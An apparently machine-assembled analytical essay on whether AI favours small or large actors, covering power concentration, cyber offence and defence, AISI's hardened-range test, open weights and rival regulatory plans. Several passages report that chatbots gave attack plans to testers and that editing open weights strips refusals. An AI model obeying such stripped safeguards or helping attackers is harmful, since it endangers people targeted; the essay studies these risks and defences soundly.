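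In the second essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond predicted "a net weakening of liberal governments relative to the rest of society", because private organisations adopt AI faster than governments do and constitutions restrain them less. Suppose AI could detect lies almost perfectly. An American court couldn't make a defendant take the test, because the constitution protects people from having to incriminate themselves. The law also bars employers from demanding lie-detector tests, but it would be very hard to enforce against an employer who secretly recorded an employee's face and had AI analyse it.

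Hammond's third essay for the Foundation for American Innovation uses taxis as a small-scale example. Cities used to license taxis and set their standards. Then Uber and Lyft arrived with their own ratings and prices. In markets such as New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. Hammond expects AI to do the same to schools, courts and safety inspectors, as people who can afford better private services switch to them.

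The taxi example supports the claim that governments can lose control, but it is weaker evidence that individuals gain it. Passengers got better service, but the power to set rules passed from a public commission to a few large companies. Hammond's own forecast also gives power to a few. In it, the owners of the best-protected AI companies form a new elite by the early 2030s, and after 2040 some individuals are as powerful as today's large corporations. People who can't afford private security stay inside city limits.

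Hammond also cites a counterexample from the 19th-century United States. As railways and the telegraph spread, politicians in Washington could monitor distant officials more closely, and the federal bureaucracy grew. AI makes monitoring easier still, so a government that adopts it could expand in the same way. After the internet helped bring down governments in the Arab Spring, China's rulers invested more in online surveillance, a response that weaker states did not have.

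Hammond has since given both outcomes equal weight. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that AI able to match people at most tasks could push a society towards a "despotic Leviathan", a state that watches and controls everyone, or an "absent Leviathan", a state that has lost its authority to private groups armed with AI. They borrow the idea of a narrow corridor from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only where state and society are about equally strong. If they are right, who gains most could vary by country, with the state gaining where it was already strong and losing where it was weak or slow.

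### Small teams that do large jobs

If ten people with AI agents can do the work of a thousand, small firms might compete with large ones. Hammond forecast in 2023 that teams of as few as three people would create companies worth billions of dollars by 2032 to 2035. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has predicted one-person companies of that value. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention his prediction alongside an early experiment in which Anthropic let an AI model make every important decision for a small online shop. The model made some comically bad choices, and the shop lost money.

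Three years after Hammond's forecast, individuals are doing work that used to need a team. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used agents to take data belonging to about 200 companies. Lu and Weis each set a factoring record with help from agents, but they used their employers' machines. A very small team can still depend on a very large organisation. For example, a three-person company that rents all its AI from one developer has little protection if that developer raises its prices or launches a rival product.

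AI developers are also well placed to do more with fewer people, because they get the newest models first and pay the least to run them. Anthropic's 950 agents searched DNA databases for enzymes for less than a day and did as many hours of work as ten full-time employees do in a year. Nobody had a reason to refuse that work, but a developer that used agents on this scale for a project its staff objected to would need ten fewer people to agree. Someone could notice and report such a project only if some employees were still involved. 80,000 Hours describes a possible outcome in which a few organisations have the best AI and a few people run each of them.

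A small headcount can therefore mean opposite things. In a new firm of three, it means that people without much money can attempt something large. If a company has replaced 10,000 employees and only three executives remain, they no longer have to deal with employees who might have objected to their plans. Output per worker would rise in both cases, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

### What limits any single actor

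80,000 Hours ranks power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but it also lists several obstacles that could stop one actor from gaining too much. Power is still fairly spread out. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1%. Most people with power would lose if a single rival took control, so they have a strong reason to prevent it. Competition between developers also gives ordinary customers better models, and a company that abused its position could lose customers to its competitors.

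Much depends on whether one developer can pull far ahead. AI that improves AI could set off a feedback loop that makes a lead of a few months too large for anyone to close. If the loop is weak, rivals will keep catching up. The performance effect lets leaders stay ahead even without a feedback loop, but a lead of a few months over several competitors falls far short of control of a country.

Slow adoption also protects people for a while, because staff can still object during the years an organisation takes to replace them. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every human task by 2047, and a 50% chance that it would have automated every occupation by 2116. Part of that gap may come from how the researchers understood the questions, and AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected.

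Distrust of AI could protect people too. A plotter who suspects that AI agents might disobey, or obey someone else, has a good reason to keep using people. If developers make AI more reliably obedient, plotters will lose this worry along with everyone else.

In June 2026, Anthropic disagreed with the US government's order to bar foreigners from its best models but obeyed it the same day. This suggests that states, at least, can still restrain developers. It should reassure people who worry about AI companies more than people who worry about governments, since the order came from a handful of officials.

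### Using AI and controlling it

Etzioni's distinction between who may use AI and who controls it explains how many of these arguments can be right at once. Etzioni's example in GeekWire is a dam. A few owners control the turbines, but anyone can plug into the grid, and building more power lines doesn't change who owns the dam. Similarly, AI can spread to everyone while its ownership stays the same or becomes more concentrated.

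Wider use and greater inequality can even have the same cause. In a hypothetical industry, 1,000 small firms each produce one unit and one large company produces 1,000. If AI doubles each small firm's output and quadruples the large company's, the small firms together produce 2,000 units and the large company produces 4,000. AI has helped every owner a great deal, but the small firms' share of output has fallen from a half to a third.

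Control of an AI tool includes the power to withdraw it. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, its users had no say, while anyone running an open-weight model could keep working. Publishing a model's weights therefore gives people some control over it as well as the ability to use it, which is all a cheaper subscription provides.

The balance can also change over time. Etzioni notes that the printing press first broke the Church's hold on scripture and, four centuries later, helped William Randolph Hearst build a newspaper empire. Etzioni asks whether access to AI or power over it is now growing faster, but does not answer. Counting users can't settle this, because their number would rise in either case. It would be more useful to know how quickly they could switch suppliers and how much of the world's computing power the few largest organisations own.

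## Compare who can defend themselves

An attacker gains an advantage from AI only if it improves the attacker's abilities more than the target's defences. A thief who uses an AI agent to find weak websites gains little against a company that has already used its own agent to repair its site, but may gain a lot against a village clinic that hasn't updated its booking page in five years.

### When both sides invest more

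Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attacker and defender both increase their investment. Equal increases often don't cancel out. For example, a wall along half of a border is of little use, because attackers can go around it. Spending twice as much money completes the wall and makes it far more than twice as useful.

Their software example concerns zero days, flaws that an attacker knows about but the software's developers and users don't. AI that finds flaws faster acts like extra investment by both sides. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and fixes D. If the two search independently:

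zero days available to the attacker = A × (N − D) ÷ N

The fraction (N − D) ÷ N is the chance that the defender has missed any given flaw the attacker finds. In an invented program with 100 flaws, the results are:

| Flaws the attacker finds | Zero days if the defender finds as many | Zero days if the defender finds half as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 30 | 21 | 25.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
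| 70 | 21 | 45.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

At first, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both helps the attacker. Once each has found more than half of the flaws, the defender has fixed most of what the attacker finds, and further searching helps the defender. A defender that finds only half as many flaws as the attacker sees no such improvement in this table, because it would have to keep searching after the attacker had found everything before its position improved.

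The pattern depends on whether the defender can cover every weak point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defenses can do this, because interceptors would get in each other's way. In their missile model, doubling both sides' stocks doubles the number of hits, so mass production helps the attacker at every scale. Defensive drones might do better, since one drone could hover near a target and stop several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

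The software model also makes some large assumptions. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, which would help the defender. The model assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, although developers add them as they write more code. It also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but attackers can still use the flaw on any computer whose owner hasn't installed the fix.

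It isn't clear which half of the table describes software today. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in October. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws. This is encouraging, but nobody knows how many flaws remain, so those repairs could cover most of them or only a small fraction. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported later in November doesn't show which half applies either, because those attacks used familiar weaknesses.

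### Which defenders benefit

According to techUK, the NCSC judges in its November 2026 annual review that well-resourced organisations will gain most from AI defence. It expects those with old technology and small budgets to fall behind and become more attractive targets. The NCSC forecast such a "digital divide" in May 2025.

This is a judgement about the future, but some of the conditions for it already exist. In 2024, UK public bodies classed 28% of their computer systems as risky and outdated, according to POST, which advises the UK Parliament on science and technology. Medium-sized and large businesses were more likely than smaller ones to be adopting AI tools, while almost half of all businesses said AI wasn't relevant to them, according to techUK's *Government publish the cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*. The survey asked about AI in general, so it doesn't show how many used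 AI for security.

The need to respond quickly could widen the divide. After a test of new AI models in December, the NCSC advised organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days, and to take systems offline if they can't scan, repair or monitor them properly. A bank has staff on duty at night who can do this, but a clinic with one part-time technician probably doesn't. If the clinic has to take the old computer that runs its X-ray machine offline, it may have no replacement.

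A small organisation can avoid some of this work by renting its software from a supplier that installs repairs for all its customers at once. techUK also points out that AI could bring advanced defence to organisations that could never afford it before. Project Glasswing also worked through suppliers, giving the makers of shared software first use of Anthropic's strongest model. But customers who rely on a supplier's defences also suffer when those defences fail.

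### Why defenders may use AI more slowly

Defenders face obstacles besides money. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, 2026) that attackers mostly face technical problems, while defenders mostly face organisational ones. Martin (2026) explains why in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's agent can tell at once whether a break-in worked, and automated tools do well with such clear feedback. A defender often can't tell whether a change prevented an attack or nobody was going to attack.

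Defenders also work on live systems, where a faulty repair can cut off remote staff and a new firewall rule can stop a company from taking orders. Because such mistakes are so damaging, Chismon thinks a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

An attacker can use a less reliable agent than a defender can. Suppose a defender's agent makes 1,000 changes, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a serious outage. The chance of at least one outage is 63%, so the agent is too dangerous to leave unsupervised. If an attacker's agent makes 1,000 attempts, each with an independent 0.1% chance of success, it has the same 63% chance of breaking in at least once, which makes it useful to the attacker.

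Jacob Krell, a director at the security company Suzu Labs, replied in Global Security Mag that attackers can't leave an agent unsupervised either. If it contacts the wrong person or leaves evidence, its operator may go to prison, whereas an engineer who breaks the company network may face discipline or a lawsuit. In the example, if each attempt also had a 0.1% chance of exposing the attacker, exposure would be as likely as success. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention a related suggestion by the political scientist Jon Lindsay that, as attacks grow, they may eventually become harder to hide than to trace, which would favour defenders.

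Krell's reply is strongest for criminals who live where the police can reach them. State hackers have their own government's protection, so Chismon's argument applies to them almost in full. Even for ordinary criminals, an arrest usually comes after the damage, if it comes at all.

Both men think defenders can reduce their disadvantage. Krell recommends approving low-risk, reversible actions in advance, and Chismon would start with tasks such as summarising reports for human analysts. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* notes that developers can look for flaws before an application goes live, when a mistake does little harm. Software companies may therefore benefit from AI defence sooner than the organisations that run their products.

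Chismon's argument also complicates the NCSC's prediction that well-resourced organisations will gain most. Large organisations can afford AI defence but may be slow to trust it with live systems. A large hospital company, for example, may need several departments to approve a change. The village clinic could let an agent update its booking page tonight, since patients could telephone if the page stopped working, but small organisations like it may lack the money or skill to set the agent up.

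### A weak attacker against a strong target

The best recent evidence on this contest comes from a test that AISI published on 1 December. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated network for a company doing sensitive research, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

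An individual could pay either sum, but AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. AISI had also turned off some built-in Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh as saying that the test doesn't show a model could evade a capable security team. He also said that many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

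A security team could make a large difference. If it had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder each hour, it would catch about 55% of attacks lasting 15.4 hours and about 89% of those lasting 42.6 hours. A faster model would therefore help the attacker even if it were no better at breaking in. The attacker also needs a model that won't refuse. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, an open-weight model with this ability could appear in the first half of 2027.

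For now, a weak attacker faces serious obstacles against a well-staffed target, but a lack of technical skill has become a much smaller one. If both sides eventually have similar tools, the result may depend on what people can add to them. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a defence think tank, lists rare skills, insiders and operations that combine hacking with physical action. A state is more likely than a lone criminal to have all of these.

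### A weak attacker against a weak target

Small attackers have the clearest net gain when their target is also weak. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports the NCSC's view that the recent attack tools made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Those attacks are enough against a target with an old password and nobody monitoring its systems, so the attacker doesn't need the best model.

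Lower costs also change who is worth attacking. Suppose an attack on a small shop takes $500 of a criminal's time and brings in $100 on average. Nobody would attack the shop for money. If an agent can do the same work for $20, the attack makes an $80 profit, and so does an attack on each of thousands of similar shops. Brundage and colleagues predicted this change in 2018.

MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) objects that fast automated attacks are much older than AI agents. WannaCry, a ransomware program, spread without human help to an estimated 3 to 16 million computers, which is a good reason not to credit AI with inventing attacks on that scale. But WannaCry relied on one flaw, whereas an AI agent can look at the result of each attempt and try something else. A defender who could once have stopped an attack by fixing one flaw may now have to fix several.

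Simple defences help a lot because most of the weaknesses have known remedies. A shop that changes its passwords and installs updates may again make an attack cost more than the criminal can earn from it. Each successful attack may be small, so the total harm will depend on how many shops do this.

### A strong attacker against a weak target

States and rich criminal groups can exploit the same neglected weaknesses on a larger scale. techUK notes that even state-linked intruders often used flaws the victim could already have fixed. They don't have to use up their best methods on such targets. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned in the lecture reported by RUSI that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure.

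Much of that technology is hard to repair. According to ITPro, the energy sector still uses systems that nobody meant to connect to the internet. A strong attacker can search thousands of them at once, keep access for months and choose when to use it. The NCSC doesn't expect AI to change attackers' goals fundamentally (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026), so AI would mainly let a state that already wanted to disrupt power supplies reach more of them.

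A strong attacker can also reach a well-defended target through a weaker one. A defence company may guard its own network well but send drawings to a small workshop whose network is poorly protected. Only one in ten businesses in the government's survey reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers.

Large organisations can be vulnerable too. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions disclosed disruption to its online services on 27 November, and later confirmed a cyberattack. The prime minister said AI tools appeared to have made the attack possible, according to IBTimes UK. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, so we can't yet tell whether it was a strong or weak one.

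This contest probably gives the attacker the largest total gain of the three. The evidence consists mostly of official forecasts and of attacks that may not have used AI, so it is weaker than the evidence that AI makes simple attacks cheaper. But the attacker's advantages reinforce each other. It can make more attempts, has less reason to fear arrest if it works for a state, and can do more with what it steals.

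### Surveillance as defence

States can also protect weak targets by watching for attackers. The NCSC's Early Warning service sent organisations reports of more than 50 million security events in 12 months, according to techUK. ITPro reports that it alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected break-ins. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports that the British government has also committed £40 million to a unit that will monitor and respond to uncontrolled AI bots. A clinic could not collect this information itself, and a small attacker has few ways to learn what the state has seen.

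These services watch computer networks, but police can also use AI to watch people, by searching messages, payments and camera recordings that officers would never have time to examine. This could stop small groups that are planning physical attacks, because they often have to buy materials, travel or recruit helpers. Such surveillance therefore offsets some of the help AI gives these groups, and it adds to the power of the state.

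Even an accurate system for detecting people who are planning attacks would flag many innocent people. If 500 people in a country of 50 million were planning a serious attack, a system that flagged 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would produce 450 correct alarms and about 50,000 false ones. Fewer than one in 100 of the people flagged would be planning an attack. AI could help the police check all these leads, but only by examining the private lives of thousands of innocent people more closely.

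False alarms are a serious problem for a police force that has to justify each search in court. An abusive government may hardly mind them, because fear of investigation also discourages lawful opposition. The study of facial recognition in China that Etzioni cites suggests how much a state can gain this way.

When a state targets its critics, it is the stronger side. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber 'Perfect Storm'* reports Horne's statement that Iran is almost certainly using cyber activity to help repress people in Britain whom it considers a threat. He was warning about hacking in general, but AI that searches stolen messages would make it easier to follow more of these people at once. Critics in Britain can ask the police and the NCSC for help, while those inside Iran would have to ask the government that is watching them.

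## Choose safeguards for small and large actors

Restricting access to a strong AI model makes it harder for weak attackers to use, but it also means that only a few organisations can use it. Publishing the weights gives small companies, researchers and poorer countries a model that nobody can take away from them, but it gives attackers the same model. A developer can relax restrictions later, but can't take back weights it has published.

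Policymakers worry about both sides of this trade-off. RAND ran 26 games in which officials, executives and researchers responded to economic crises caused by AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that players repeatedly feared that a few companies in control of the technology could resist oversight and capture political processes.

| Safeguard | Effect on small actors | Effect on large actors |
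|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Slows or stops people who depend on a commercial model | Little, if they have specialists or their own model |
| Verifying users | Keeps out anonymous attackers and some honest people without credentials | Little, since an established organisation can usually pass |
| Staged release | Weak attackers and weak defenders both wait | Approved companies and the developer get a head start |
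| Open weights | Full control for anyone with the hardware, including attackers | Developers lose some of their lead; states gain independence from foreign suppliers |
| Screening at suppliers | A serious obstacle to harmful physical projects | Little, if they can make the goods or compel someone else to |
| Public help for weak defenders | Protects small organisations and takes easy targets from small attackers | Takes the same targets from states and rich criminals |
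| Checks on powerful users | Some protection against abuse | Limits what leaders can do without anyone else's agreement |

A government that chose only refusals, verification and staged release would hold back weak attackers while doing little about strong ones.

### Refusals and identity checks

A developer that keeps its weights private can protect the model with several layers of safeguards, which the computer scientist Stephen Casper describes in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). The developer can leave dangerous research out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, scan questions and answers, and watch each account for suspicious patterns. The best refusal training takes more than a million hours of processor time, because the developer has to find the tricks that get past it and train against them. Casper considers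 the layers together quite strong, though not perfect. However, a model that knows less about dangerous viruses is also less useful to legitimate virologists.

Many models fall well short of this standard. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, gave more than 130 models hundreds of requests that someone plotting an attack might make. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The test was strict, since a model failed if it gave even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. It also didn't measure whether a person could have acted on the answers.

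Safeguards have failed even on the leading companies' chatbots. Investigators at the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to the office's November report. Antonia Juelich, who interviewed former Boko Haram members, cites the report in Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*.

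Some requests with military uses look harmless. Juelich's interviewees had used AI to learn how to jump motorcycles over defensive trenches, and a sports fan might ask much the same question. A developer that judges each request separately will answer it. Monitoring the whole account makes it easier to notice what the answers could be used for together, though an organised group can use several accounts.

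Identity checks let a developer help a known security professional with work it refuses to do for a stranger. They fail when someone sells or steals an approved account, and attackers in Britain were already using illegally resold access to commercial models in November. Checks can also favour the wrong people, because a volunteer who maintains free software may have no employer to vouch for them, while an intelligence service can set up a real company and staff it.

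### Suppliers and weak defenders

Suppliers of sensitive materials or equipment can screen orders by checking who the customer is and whether the order makes sense for that customer. This check happens after the planning is over and works whichever AI model the customer used. It also applies to the physical steps, where most small actors still get stuck, so it can keep those steps hard even if AI has made planning effortless.

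Screening is only as good as the least careful supplier a buyer can reach. Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson (2026) warn in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that AI may also help buyers get around export controls and avoid detection.

Public help for weak defenders hinders both small and large attackers without restricting anyone's access to tools. A government could pay someone to scan the village clinic's booking site, install repairs and restore the records after an attack. It is hard to reach thousands of clinics and shops, though, and many don't know they need help. A scheme that relies on applications will mostly help organisations that already have someone to fill in the form.

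### The argument over open weights

People who defend open weights say that broad access improves everyone's defences. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) summarises their argument that more researchers can audit a published model, pursue different kinds of safety research and find weaknesses together. Open weights also protect users from sudden withdrawals like the one Anthropic's customers experienced in June.

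The same paper argues that open-weight models have less protection, favour attackers over defenders, and cannot be recalled. Testing before release therefore matters more than it does for a closed model, but the paper suggests that such tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. If testers fail to get dangerous help from a model, a more patient person may still succeed after its release.

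In Tech Against Terrorism's test, open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones at refusing requests until somebody edited their weights to remove the refusals. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 97 out of 100 before this edit and about 3 afterwards. A model of that size may not contain much dangerous knowledge, but all the altered models in the test failed, and newer models contain more.

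Few attackers would have to do the editing themselves. Casper says a search of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, finds about 15,000 uncensored ones. Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 entries there advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards. These counts show how easy such models are to get, but they don't measure how many attackers use them, since many people want the models for harmless reasons.

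A technical solution could settle part of the dispute. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for better ways to make a model "unlearn" dangerous abilities, and for tests in which researchers retrain a model for misuse. If unlearning worked reliably, a developer could publish a model that was excellent at designing clinics but couldn't help anyone make weapons. Unlearning would help less with hacking, because defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers.

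Both sides of this debate have commercial interests in it. Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, have disagreed all year about China and open models, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells chips that can run both open and closed ones. These interests are a reason to examine both men's arguments carefully, but they don't make either man wrong.

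A government with few testers should concentrate on the first open model to reach a dangerous level of ability. That release helps attackers much more than later models that only match it, which give them almost nothing new.

### Which choices could enable an attack

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026 by Casper, Juelich and others, examines how such a release could end in disaster. In a pre-mortem, people suppose that something has gone wrong and work back to the mistakes that could have caused it. The paper defines a major event as a terrorist incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

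The study looks for mistakes by developers, distributors and governments. In the Harvard Gazette interview, Casper says the AI involved will probably be either a closed model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model. A developer could therefore contribute by leaving out some layers of protection, or by publishing a capable model without first removing dangerous knowledge. Someone could then download the model, strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars at most, and upload the result. The distributor, meaning the site that hosts the model, would then have to decide whether to keep offering it.

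Governments can leave gaps in safeguards by testing for too few risks. The US government has agreements to test leading developers' models before release, but these cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Guardrails Under Test*, there seem to be no plans to measure systematically how models respond to requests for help with terrorism. An executive order of June 2026 made pre-release review voluntary, so a developer with weak safeguards could decline it.

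The Belfer study ends with nine predictions about the first major attack, written so that events could prove them wrong. Until an attack happens, the study's account is a reasoned forecast. It applies best to attackers who need someone else's model, because a government that trains its own can choose what the model refuses.

### Planning around the lone attacker

Hersman and Nelson think AI companies have prepared too much for one person with a pandemic virus, and too little for states and organised groups. They welcome the work on pandemics, but point out that some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic without saying whether those models could help with chemical or improvised explosive attacks, which involve different steps. They also argue that someone who explores a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, so a company that watches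 only for the worst case could miss an early warning.

They suggest that the companies focus on catastrophe out of both genuine concern and fear of legal liability. Casper's thresholds support the liability point, since he took them from AI laws' definitions of a critical incident or critical risk. A developer that follows those definitions will put most of its effort into preventing attacks that could kill dozens of people at once. After their hacking trial, Aguirre and colleagues similarly advised developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers while continuing to develop advanced cyber abilities.

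Companies also lack information about states and armed groups. Much of it is classified, and Hersman and Nelson think this is partly why some developers have retreated from their safety commitments. Governments can't see the suspicious questions that users ask. Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which people with security clearance combine the two kinds of information. This should help to catch organised groups, but it would also give the state access to records of what private people ask, so the partnerships need their own limits.

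A focus on pandemics is still defensible if a single success could kill millions. Suppose, for illustration, that AI adds a 0.01% yearly chance of a pandemic attack that kills a million people, and also causes ten extra bombings a year that kill five people each. The expected deaths each year are 100 from the pandemic and 50 from the bombings. On those figures, the pandemic deserves more attention, but far from all of it. If its chance were a third as high, the bombings would deserve more.

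Breaking Defense (2026) published a similar criticism in September, urging developers to treat conventional attacks as seriously as weapons of mass destruction and to hire experts in terrorism. According to the article, this is in the companies' own interest, because a major AI-assisted attack of any kind could lead to hasty regulation, including compulsory data collection and limits on distributing models.

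### Checks on powerful users

Developers can ban a lone attacker's account, but restraining a government or the developer itself takes other methods. Logs record what someone told an AI agent to do and what it did, so that an auditor can find abuse afterwards. Shared approval stops an agent from starting certain work until people in different offices agree. This restores some of the chances to refuse that are lost when AI replaces staff. A leader can get around these safeguards by editing the logs or appointing all the approvers, if the rules allow one person to do so.

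Outside evaluators can look for abuse as it happens, if they have enough access. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not fully kept this promise, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

Evaluators also need the power and the time to act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which CAISI, the US testing centre, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, even if it did so because it was understaffed.

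For governments, the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a check modeled on the US Senate's confirmation of senior officials. Congress would have to approve a major AI system before the government could use it. This would give elected politicians other than the president a say before AI replaced soldiers and civil servants who might have refused an order, although a Congress loyal to the president could approve every system.

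Developers can also limit what governments do with their models, but governments may not accept those limits. Early in 2026, the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the department could reasonably have refused to buy Claude, since no army wants to depend on a supplier that can switch off its tools. Patel objects that the government instead tried to punish Anthropic, in a way that would force other contractors to keep Claude out of their work for the Pentagon.

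Both sides of that dispute were large actors. If the company wins, a private firm decides what an elected government may do, but if the government wins, nobody outside it can enforce a limit on surveillance. Laws enforced by courts would leave the decision to neither side, but legislatures move slowly.

### Rival plans

Amodei's plan for legislation, published on 30 November 2026, is mostly about restraining developers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five elements, which La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* summarises:

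- Developers would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of selling it.
- Government agencies or authorised outsiders would test models and could block any that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.
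- Regulators could stop the training or release of models that passed set levels of ability without matching safeguards.

The rules on internal use matter most for the balance between small and large actors. A developer can gain a great deal from a model it hasn't released, and ordinary release rules don't prevent this. The waiting period would delay this advantage but not remove it. Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His plan deals with those states mainly through talks with China and export controls.

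David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, he argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs but the many businesses that build small custom models can't. If tests and audits hypothetically cost every developer $20 million a year, they would take up 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion and half of revenue at one that earns $40 million.

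An exemption for small developers would address much of this. A framework that Anthropic published in June would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and also either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The company with $40 million would pay nothing, while one just over the revenue limit would pay 4%.

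The exemption creates a different problem, because a small developer can publish a dangerous model too. Safety advocates have long warned about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and customise. Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time, so it wants the rules to eventually depend on what a model can do. That would cover dangerous small models, but small developers would then have to pay for tests to find out whether the rules applied to them.

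Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. People harmed by a product could sue its maker, and the fear of lawsuits would make developers careful. This costs a careful small company little in advance, but it works badly when victims can't identify who made the model or when the damage exceeds the developer's assets. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and would let states pass stricter safety laws than the federal one. A small company might then have to follow many different laws, which somewhat strengthens Sacks's complaint.

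Other critics think the plan requires too little of the companies. Responding to Amodei's earlier essay, Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself when Anthropic was winning the race. The November plan partly addresses this objection by giving the government the power to block models. Mowshowitz supports the risk reports but sees no obvious way to stop a company from writing one that meets the law and hides the problem. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, US Representative Greg Casar wants to go much further and has proposed, with Senator Bernie Sanders, a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

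Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect instead that highly capable models will remain widely available, so they think society can't rely on keeping them from attackers. They want many kinds of defence, and consider resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. They accept that slowing AI can provide useful time, but criticise people who treat it as the main way to keep society safe.

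Resilience doesn't depend on guessing who the attacker will be. A hospital that can work for a week without its computers is better prepared for an attack by a teenager, a criminal gang or a foreign state. But Kapoor and colleagues also argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI does. Hospitals and water companies are no exception, and a small attacker has far less to reorganise. Some of this slowness is sensible. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

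These programmes are less opposed than the arguments for them suggest. Anthropic's June framework also includes spending on resilience to biological and cyber attacks. The main disagreement is over how long anyone can keep a dangerous ability from becoming widely available. Controlling developers justifies large sacrifices if the delay lasts years, but if it lasts only months, most of the benefit has to come from what defenders do in that time.

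### A model held back for six months

Suppose a developer has a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software. It gives the model only to 200 vetted organisations for six months, then releases it to everyone. Software makers and banks gain first, because they can repair their systems before most attackers have a similar tool. The village clinic gains indirectly if its booking site runs on the repaired software. The developer's staff can use the model in their own research throughout, which may lengthen the company's lead.

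Weak attackers have to wait for access to the model, and so do small defenders outside the programme. A state's hackers lose some of the flaws they were using but keep their other methods. If they steal the model, they gain more than they would from a public release, because few of their targets have it.

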